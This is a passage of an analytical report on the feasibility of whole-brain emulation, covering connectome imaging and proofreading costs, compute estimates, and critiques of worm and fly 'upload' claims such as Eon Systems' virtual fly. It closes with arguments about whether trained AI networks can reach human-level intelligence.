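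Expansion microscopy is still too slow to scan a whole human brain in the detail needed for emulation. In one demonstration, researchers expanded a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged it in 6.5 hours. A human brain contains about 1.2 billion blocks of that size, so imaging one at that speed would take 90,000 microscopes ten years. A faster expansion system can image a whole mouse brain in a day, but its resolution is far too low to trace every neuron.

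The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, where one zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128 without harming the later tracing, which would leave about 20 million terabytes.

### How much of a mammal people have mapped

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents one for the central nervous system of a male fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is 0.2% of the brain, and by January 2025 people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain,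 and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Two American projects are each trying to scan about ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the whole brain. Changes in government funding priorities seem to have hurt one of them in 2025, but its technical work appears to be continuing.

Some of the mouse maps that made news in 2026 show connections between brain areas rather than between individual neurons. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (Liu Xia 刘霞, 2026) reports on the most detailed map so far of the mouse's motor cortex, which controls movement. Researchers analysed 547 experiments that traced where each small part of this area sends its signals, and found 16 subregions. The map is valuable for studying disease, but someone emulating a brain could not use it to find out which neuron connects to which.

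### Tracing and proofreading

Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, but it sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one. People then have to find and correct these errors. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reports the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse. Software has more places to lose track of a longer fibre, and one mistake near the cell body can disconnect everything beyond it.

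If each human neuron also took 40 hours to proofread, the 86 billion in a human brain would take 3.4 trillion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 1.7 billion people.

AI is quickly reducing the amount of human proofreading needed. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a system that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of checked reconstructions. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting neuron is. Schons estimates that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse was $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. An 80-fold cut would lower the proofreading cost to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the imaging. This fits Zanichelli and colleagues' view that the newest methods make exhaustive reconstruction affordable for pieces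 of about a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is about 450 times that size, and nobody has yet shown that the saving holds across a whole one.

The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to give each neuron a random mixture of 18 proteins, which researchers stain in expanded tissue. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18 possible mixtures, or about 262,000. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but neighbouring neurons will rarely have the same mixture, so software can reconnect a broken fibre across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. In a small block of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than single-colour labelling.

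### The price of a human connectome

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, projects about $1 by 2030. The table multiplies each price by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Cost for a human brain |
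|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for a rodent neuron | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent work on flies and larval zebrafish | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Target for a human connectome costing about $1 billion | $860 million |

The $8.6 trillion figure is probably too low for today's methods, because it is based on flies and larval fish, which have tiny neurons. The rodent figure is more relevant but less certain. Schons gives $1,000 per neuron for proofreading, while the Wellcome estimate works out to $100 to $300 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Human neurons should cost more than either estimate, since a human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain.

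Scaling by volume avoids some of these problems. Multiplying the whole Wellcome estimate by the ratio of the two brains' volumes gives $19 trillion to $57 trillion. If proofreading is 80 times cheaper, the total falls to between $0.8 trillion and $1.5 trillion, more than half of which is imaging. So AI proofreading removes most of the cost, but a human connectome is still too expensive for almost anyone unless imaging also becomes much cheaper.

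Schons expects expansion microscopy and protein barcodes to bring the cost of a first mouse connectome down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Multiplying by about 1,000 gives roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones, which a rich country could afford. The projection of $1 per neuron gives a similar total, but it requires the cost to fall a hundredfold in about five years, whereas the previous 165-fold fall took nearly forty.

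### Inferring behaviour from wiring

A complete connectome would not be enough to simulate a brain. The modeller also needs to know whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how strongly, and how that strength changes with use, as well as what makes each neuron fire. Electron microscope images show some of this indirectly, since larger synapses tend to be stronger, but they don't show most of the receptors and ion channels that determine these properties. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* says that as brain maps have grown, so has the evidence that understanding a brain takes far more than mapping it.

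Fitting the missing numbers to recordings only partly solves this, because many different settings can produce the same activity. The Allen Institute built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. It reproduced measured firing rates in each layer of the cortex, and independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But it did not reproduce the pattern of electrical currents through the layers. To correct this, researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas, even though the model had already matched the firing rates.

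The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland had the opposite problem. Its model of rat cortex contained 4.2 million very detailed neurons, but no connectome was available. Its software placed synapses where branches came close together, then removed enough of them to match average densities. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting wiring is realistic only statistically. This is a serious problem for an emulation, because what an animal has learned is in its particular connections, and a statistical average would lose it.

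Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals. Researchers would record activity in a zebrafish larva's brain, map the same brain, and train a model to predict each neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. They could then apply similar prediction rules to mammals, whose neurons they can map but mostly cannot record. This is a sensible plan, but I don't think it establishes that rules learned in a fish will hold in a human cortex.

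 Nobody has tested that yet, since the full connectome of the recorded zebrafish was still unfinished when Schons wrote.

Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so that the first human emulations would be generic, without any particular person's memories. This weakens one attraction of the emulation version of the argument, that scanning an educated adult would produce an educated digital adult. A generic brain might have to learn language and everything else from the beginning, so its model of learning would have to be accurate over years.

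### Running the model

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at different levels of detail. The dates in their table are the earliest years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. They calculated the first date by extending the trend for supercomputers and the second by extending the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
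|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 / 2023 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 / 2042 |
| Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 / 2068 |
| Those plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 / 2087 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 / 2100 |
| Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 / 2201 |

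The estimate of 10^18 operations a second for simulating spiking neurons looks ten times too low, since the inputs listed beside it (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10^19. The predicted date of 2019 for a $1 million computer that runs at 10^18 operations a second was also too early. The LineShine supercomputer performs only about 2 × 10^18 operations a second, and it cost far more than $1 million.

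Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled at their workshop thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and concentrations of small molecules. Simulating a brain at the molecular level takes ten million times as much computing power as simulating its spiking neurons. By the table's figures, LineShine is already fast enough for the spiking-neuron level but about 4.5 million times too slow for the molecular one.

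The computing requirement also depends heavily on how many compartments a model divides each neuron into. The 2008 estimate for voltages and currents assumes about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues consider one or five, and estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more, a whole brain would take at most about 3.4 × 10^17 operations a second, roughly 30,000 times less than the 2008 figure. Their minimum standard requires compartments, but nobody knows whether five would be enough.

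At this level of detail, memory is a bigger difficulty than arithmetic. The brain's state would fill 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, and a leading AI chip holds 288, so storing it would take 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Each chip takes about 36 milliseconds to read its full memory once. A simulation that had to read everything every simulated millisecond would therefore run about 36 times slower than a brain, however fast the chips could calculate.

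The chips also have to exchange spikes. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, and the model ran at 1/120th of real speed, mainly because the chips had to wait for one another's messages. The model had as many neurons as a human brain, but an average of only 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few. Its designers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains.

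The body should be easier to simulate than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human body would take about 10^14 operations a second and convincing surroundings several times that, both a tiny fraction of what the brain would need. The interaction between body and brain is harder to simulate, because hormones and other signals from the body change how neurons behave, and most current brain models leave these signals out.

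### Digital twins are a different project

Several well-funded projects announced in 2026 sound like human brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presents another model that predicts how human brains respond to complex stimuli.

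Neither involves a connectome. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the Stanford team will record from outside the head, using scanners that locate activity to within about a millimetre and sensors that time it to the millisecond. Based on the human sample described above, a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 16,000 neurons. The team hypothesizes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will recover finer detail than either contains, comparable to what implanted instruments could measure. That might work for predicting activity, but many arrangements of 16,000 neurons could produce the same signal, so a good prediction would not show that the model had found the right one.

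In this report's terms, these models are simulations. They don't fit the popular meaning of "digital twin", which IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) gives as a re-creation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt. Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity also help to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about both questions. Success with these models would be progress more towards the trained-network version of step 2 than towards emulation.

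### How much detail could be unnecessary

Optimists reply that an emulation would need less biological detail than these estimates assume. An emulator for an old games console reproduces its memory and processor but not the voltages in its transistors, and the games still run. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that brains could be simplified in a similar way, perhaps by replacing all the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for how signals change its strength. They also expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because researchers could use a working emulation to find out which details they can remove.

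This reply is strongest on computing, since the hardware more or less exists if simulating spiking neurons is enough. It helps much less with scanning, because even the simplest model that preserves an individual's knowledge needs that individual's neural connections, which have to be imaged and traced. Modeling groups of neurons instead would avoid most of the tracing, but participants in the 2007 workshop doubted that any model coarser than spiking neurons could capture what is specific to one brain.

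Researchers also don't yet know which details a simulation can safely omit. Candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the 500 to 850 small signalling proteins found in mouse brains. No sensor can track most of these proteins in a living animal. To find out which details matter, researchers would need to build a complete model of a small brain and remove things until the model's behaviour changes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an animal with under a million neurons.

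### When it might happen

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. If it does, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But Schons says costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the end of the century. The Allen Institute also estimates a few decades, but its article draws on the 2025 report, which one of its researchers co-wrote, so its estimate is not independent support.

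Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could speed it up. AI could too, as it already has in proofreading. Schons doubts that AI will speed up everything, because the work has dozens of interdependent stages, and many of them involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. The neuroscience might also be harder than expected, for instance if modelling a neuron requires hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

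Much more capable AI might overcome some of these obstacles by designing better microscopes, running laboratories or working out how neurons behave from their structure. But an AI that could do most of that research unaided would be close to human level, so step 2 of the trained-network version would be complete before anyone had emulated a human brain.

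## Testing a claim that a brain has been emulated

Nobody can emulate a human brain, but researchers have been modelling a worm's nervous system since the early 1990s and have had a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain since 2024. This work is the best evidence so far of how much of a brain's behaviour depends on its wiring alone. Several people have announced that they had "uploaded" one of these animals, and the gaps in those announcements help show what a convincing claim would need.

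### Forty years of worm models

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of how those neurons connect, pieced together from five worms. Any laptop can run 302 simple model neurons, so if wiring were enough for an emulation, someone would probably have emulated the worm's nervous system long ago.

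Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes several attempts that stalled. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head and did little else. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react correctly. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, still exists but has made little progress towards a whole-brain model in ten years, mainly for lack of data. David Dalrymple, who started a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020, but abandoned the project a year later.

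In 2014 Timothy Busbice used the worm's wiring to control a robot, and some people online called it an uploaded worm. According to *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms*, Busbice seems to have set the strength of every connection to either +1 or −1. Researchers in Beijing released a much more careful model in 2024. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* notes that this model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, can only zigzag forward, and does not learn.

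Most of the missing information is about how each connection and cell works. Until recently, measuring this required attaching an electrode to each neuron by hand, and a skilled person can manage about three neurons at once. Most of the worm's neurons also produce signals that vary smoothly in strength rather than all-or-nothing spikes, so a modeller needs to know more than whether each cell fires. The measured values also change as the worm learns, so even perfect measurements would describe the worm at only one moment.

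The Hiroshima team instead chose values that produced the right behaviour. Many wrong values would also make a virtual worm react to a poke, so a model built this way may respond wrongly to any other stimulus.

This history doesn't show that emulating a worm is impossible. Few people have worked on it, and microscopes that can film nearly all of a worm's neurons at once arrived only after most of these projects had stalled. Asterisk proposes filming thousands of worms and using machine learning to infer the equations for each neuron and connection. But in April 2026, forty years after White's map, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* still proposed the worm for a "first actual attempt" at building a whole-brain model up from its molecules and wiring. The Allen Institute expects that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years. That may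 be right, but people have been making similar predictions about the worm since the 1990s.

### What the fly models got right

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A modeller can treat it as a table with one row and one column for each neuron, where each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The table has about 19 billion entries, and more than 99 per cent of them are zero.

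Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this table into a working model the same year. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals while slowly leaking charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how little else the model contains. Every neuron has the same threshold, leak and delays. The strength of a connection is k × s × n, where n is the number of synapses, s is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and k is one constant for the entire brain, which Shiu's team set by trial and error.

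Surprisingly, this crude model works for some behaviours. When the team switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that silencing the neurons picked out by the taste simulation blocked the response in living flies. This is good evidence because the model identified a handful of cells among 139,000, and the experiment confirmed that they mattered. The model also identified circuits involved in grooming.

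It leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between cell types, and any change with experience. It therefore can't learn, and it falls well short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation. Asterisk notes that Shiu has been open about these simplifications.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the wiring of 64 cell types from connectome data and repeated it across the visual field, producing a model of tens of thousands of neurons. They then trained the unknown values so that the network could detect motion in videos. Although trained only for this task, the model predicted the activity that dozens of earlier experiments had recorded in real neurons. However, it covers only one part of the brain. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, also writes in *No,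 a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the circuit is a template drawn from many repeated samples, so the model does not describe any particular fly.

Both models support the optimists' view that wiring holds a lot of the information an emulation needs. But flies are an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that fly brains differ little between individuals and that wiring drives most of what flies do, whereas learning plays a much larger role in a mammal's cortex. So a method that ignores learning should do better on a fly than on a person.

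The FlyWire map also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons turn commands from the brain into movements of the legs and wings. Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), gives the total as 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types.

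Within days of the map's publication in September 2026, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault looked at the code where it was available and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The creator of one simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it was overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others, so it was hardly using what it saw. Other projects added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and that network could have produced the behavior without it.

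### Eon Systems' virtual fly

The best-known claim came six months earlier. Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, wrote on 8 March 2026 that his team had uploaded a fruit fly. In Andregg (2026), *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, he called it "a real uploaded animal". The accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained what was happening. The system repeats four steps:

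1. Something in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and activity spreads through its 140,000 or so neurons.
3. Software reads a few output neurons that Eon's staff picked by hand. Two of them control steering and another controls forward speed, while others start grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain.
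4. These signals go to controllers in a virtual body with 87 joints. The controllers have already learned to walk by imitating real flies, and they work out how to move each leg. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain model therefore selects among a few actions and steers, but the controllers produce the walking movements. The demonstration also includes Lappalainen's visual model, although Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

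This makes the video very weak evidence about the brain model. Carboncopies argues that even random signals, or the brain of another species, could produce fly-like behaviour through a body that already has such behaviour built in. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. A programmer could probably get a similar video from three rules: groom when dusty, eat when touching food, and otherwise walk towards the food.

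Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Someone who knows their positions can predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to simplify the body, but the brain corresponds to the driver. We can't learn much about the brain by watching the body do simple things in an undemanding environment, just as we can't learn much about a driver by watching a car on an empty, straight road.

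Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without saying what the figure measured. The launch text reproduced by Human Progress gives a figure of 95% for Shiu's earlier model without a body. Eon's technical post explains neither figure. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates said Eon should compare the simulated fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures. He added that the simulated fly does not fly. The article also notes that the model combines data from several animals, so it is unclear which fly Eon is supposed to have uploaded.

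The technical post is much more careful than the announcement. It acknowledges that hunger, mating, hormones and learning change how a real fly responds to the same input, and that the model mostly lacks these influences. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had been working since December 2025 on an experiment that turned out to be a good answer to Eon. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. Random connections carried readings from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate network, called a decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The team left the worm's wiring fixed and trained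 only the decoder, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The decoder had learned to make the fly walk, and it needed the worm's neurons only as a source of varied signals that changed as the legs moved.

The sphinx differs from Eon's system. Eon had published no code or paper, so Brunton's group had to choose its own design, and Eon says it set the links between its brain model and the controllers by hand. But in both systems a trained component produces the walking, so a viewer who sees realistic walking learns something about that component and hardly anything about the brain connected to it.

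The experiment has weaknesses too. Brunton's group wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but did not try one, and a reviewer asked for that test. Two reviewers also pointed out that worms crawl in a rhythm. The decoder might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to drive the gait, in which case the worm's wiring did contribute something. Making a worm's brain navigate by sight might be much harder. One reviewer asked how the group would have recognised a meaningless model if it hadn't known from the start that the brain came from the wrong animal, and the paper doesn't provide a way to do so.

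A simulated animal can move realistically without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network that researchers trained on the movements of real flies.

### Evidence that the right wiring helps

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a connectome still adds something when a trained decoder is in place, contrary to what a reader might conclude from the sphinx. Its system, FlyGM, passes signals through the FlyWire connectome. Training leaves the wiring unchanged but sets how sensory information enters, how each neuron responds, and how the output neurons control the body.

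The team compared the real wiring with three alternatives, all trained in the same way: a shuffled connectome, in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had random partners; a completely random network of the same size; and an ordinary artificial network with no fly wiring. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction the virtual fly faced as it walked. The tasks ranged in difficulty from walking slowly in a straight line to walking faster while turning sharply.

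| Network | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Shuffled wiring, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The headline comparison, between the first row and the shuffled network, is slightly unfair because only the first network had synapse counts and signs. In the fair comparison, between the second row and the shuffled network, the real wiring still does better, but by 2.6 degrees instead of 5.3 on the hardest task. About half of the advantage on that task therefore came from the counts and signs. Those are also real data from the fly, but the experiment doesn't show whether a shuffled network with its own counts and signs would have done as well.

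Shuffling also destroys large-scale features such as the symmetry between the left and right halves of the brain. A network that kept those features and scrambled only the fine details might do nearly as well as the real one. Testing this would matter for emulation because most of the cost of a connectome goes into getting the fine details right.

The FlyGM and sphinx results are compatible. The shuffled network in FlyGM also learned to walk, just less accurately, so a network can walk with the wrong wiring, though the right wiring can improve its walking. FlyGM isn't an emulation either. It learned by imitating an ordinary artificial network, and Jin and colleagues scored it on its movements. They report that its internal activity is broadly consistent with experiments on real flies, but that is a much looser check than predicting what individual neurons do.

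### Whether uploading comes in degrees

Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge put the experts' criticisms to him. He said that he doesn't think of uploading "as a binary concept", that it has different levels, and that nobody yet knows how much biology an upload has to capture. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, his colleague Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, agreed that the result is not a full copy of a fly. Shiu suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model rather than an upload.

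Andregg has a point, since even the strict definition of emulation refers to a chosen level of detail, and a model can be more or less accurate at that level. But if using a connectome is enough to make a model a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Claims about degrees of emulation are useful only if those degrees can be measured. Eon says it is drafting a framework for measuring them, while Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard criteria.

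Step 2 needs only intelligent behaviour, but it still matters whether a model works like a brain inside. Nobody can test a model in every situation, and its internal causes are the reason to trust an emulation in the untested ones. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An accurate emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

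A convincing claim to have emulated a brain should therefore pass at least these tests:

1. The model should predict recordings of individual neurons that nobody used to build or tune it. Lappalainen's model does this for part of the visual system. Some of the recordings should come from unfamiliar situations, because a purely statistical model can often predict the next second of activity from the previous one. A fly also has a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves round as the fly turns, and an emulated fly should have the same patch moving in the same way.

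2. Interfering with the model should have the same effects as interfering with the animal. Researchers can silence or activate neurons in living animals with light and do the same in the model. Shiu's model has passed this test for feeding. In the worm, researchers could in principle silence each of the 302 neurons and then each of the 45,451 possible pairs, which would be very hard for a model to match by luck.

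3. The model should beat control networks that have the same body, the same trained components and the same amount of training. The controls should include shuffled and random wiring, another animal's connectome, and a short list of hand-written rules. If one of them does equally well at some behaviour, that behaviour is no evidence that the brain model is right. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that without more details from Eon, it is unclear whether its fly is any more accurate than a random network would be.

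4. The model should learn as the animal does and keep what the original animal had learned. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories. A future team could train one fly to avoid a particular smell and another to avoid a different smell, scan both, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to identify them from their emulations' behaviour. This test matters most if the aim is to copy what a particular person knows. It is also the easiest to extend to people, because an examiner could question a human emulation about things that only the original person knew.

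## Deciding whether a trained network can stand in for an emulated brain

A trained network doesn't have to pass any of those tests, because nobody claims that it works like a brain inside. Step 2 of the trained-network version only requires it to do what people can do, by whatever means training finds. But while an accurate emulation of a competent adult would be good at everything that adult was good at, a network might lack some ability that nobody thought to check.

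### From "brains do it" to "we can build it"

Brains are physical and produce intelligence, so a machine that does the same is possible. People often defend step 2 this way, but the argument doesn't show that present methods will lead to such a machine, or when.

Chemists were once in a similar position. By the late 1880s they knew that bacteria in the roots of some plants turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use, at ordinary temperatures and pressures. The first large factory to make ammonia from the air opened in 1913 and used a quite different process, at hundreds of degrees and more than 100 atmospheres. Factories still work that way, because nobody has made the bacterial method profitable on an industrial scale. Chemists could tell from the bacteria that nitrogen from the air could be converted, but not when or how industry would do it.

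Chalmers's evolutionary argument tries to get from possibility to achievement:

- (i) Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- (ii) If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
- (iii) So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise (ii). Chalmers notes that critics could resist it by arguing that evolution needed something non-mechanical, a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes (ii) more plausible, but anyone who suspects that evolution needed such luck can now reject (i) instead.

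Chalmers didn't derive a date from the argument either. He wrote in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that no one had come close. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He acknowledged that AI's pioneers had repeatedly made reasonable-sounding predictions that failed.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The suspicion about luck is hard to dismiss because of a selection effect. However rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it did. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers the extreme case in which only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence.

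Whether our own existence is evidence against this depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, each person should reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who exists. Waking up in a room is then no evidence about how the coin landed. Finding that the room is one of the first ten makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because those rooms hold everyone if the coin landed heads but only 1% of people if it landed tails.

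Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for possibilities that contain more people. So on waking, each person should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that the room is one of the first ten only brings the odds back to even.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so under the assumption we should multiply the odds in favour of easy evolution by something like 10^1000. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. But the same reasoning also makes us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we started by giving that a nonzero probability. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the assumption.

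Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we need evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Any observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but they needn't find that crows, elephants and octopuses are clever too. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so evolving memory and tool use from that starting point probably didn't require a fluke. However, that ancestor already had a nervous system, which may have been a fluke. Octopus brains might also work in a way that could never scale up to human ability, just as a chess program can't be scaled up to do anything but play chess.

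The timing of evolution provides more evidence. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If n hard steps must happen in order, and all of them happened in time, the chance that the last came within the first fraction f of the habitable period is roughly f^n. About 80% of Earth's habitable period has passed, so seven hard steps would fit the evidence reasonably well (0.8^7 is 0.21), but twenty would not (0.8^20 is about 0.01). The model also implies that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

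This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the one remaining step could be the jump to human intelligence, which AI researchers are trying to reproduce. We also can't infer much from the timing about how hard any step was, because on the rare planets where intelligence evolves, a nearly impossible step takes about as long as a merely difficult one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives the argument perhaps moderate support, which seems right. On its own, it would be a weak basis for step 2.

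### Matching the brain's computing power

One way to avoid relying on human ingenuity would be to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total, and that simulating them through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The low end looks a thousand times too low, since the inputs they list multiply to at least 10^34. Even the LineShine supercomputer would be thousands of trillions of times too slow to perform 10^34 operations a second.

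Shulman and Bostrom thought a more efficient search than evolution might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Training a neural network is a much more efficient search. Evolution relies on random mutations that happen to help, whereas training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights at once. The computation needed to rerun evolution is therefore a poor guide to the computation needed for training.

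A single working brain is a more useful comparison. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer would need to be to perform tasks as well as a brain, whether or not it worked like one. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on three methods.

Carlsmith's most important method was to count the operations that the brain's mechanisms seem to perform. If 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to process, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, the range he found plausible. His second method took artificial systems that do roughly the same job as the retina or the visual cortex and scaled up their computing requirements to a whole brain. The third used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts,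 enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second if each erasure uses the physical minimum of energy.

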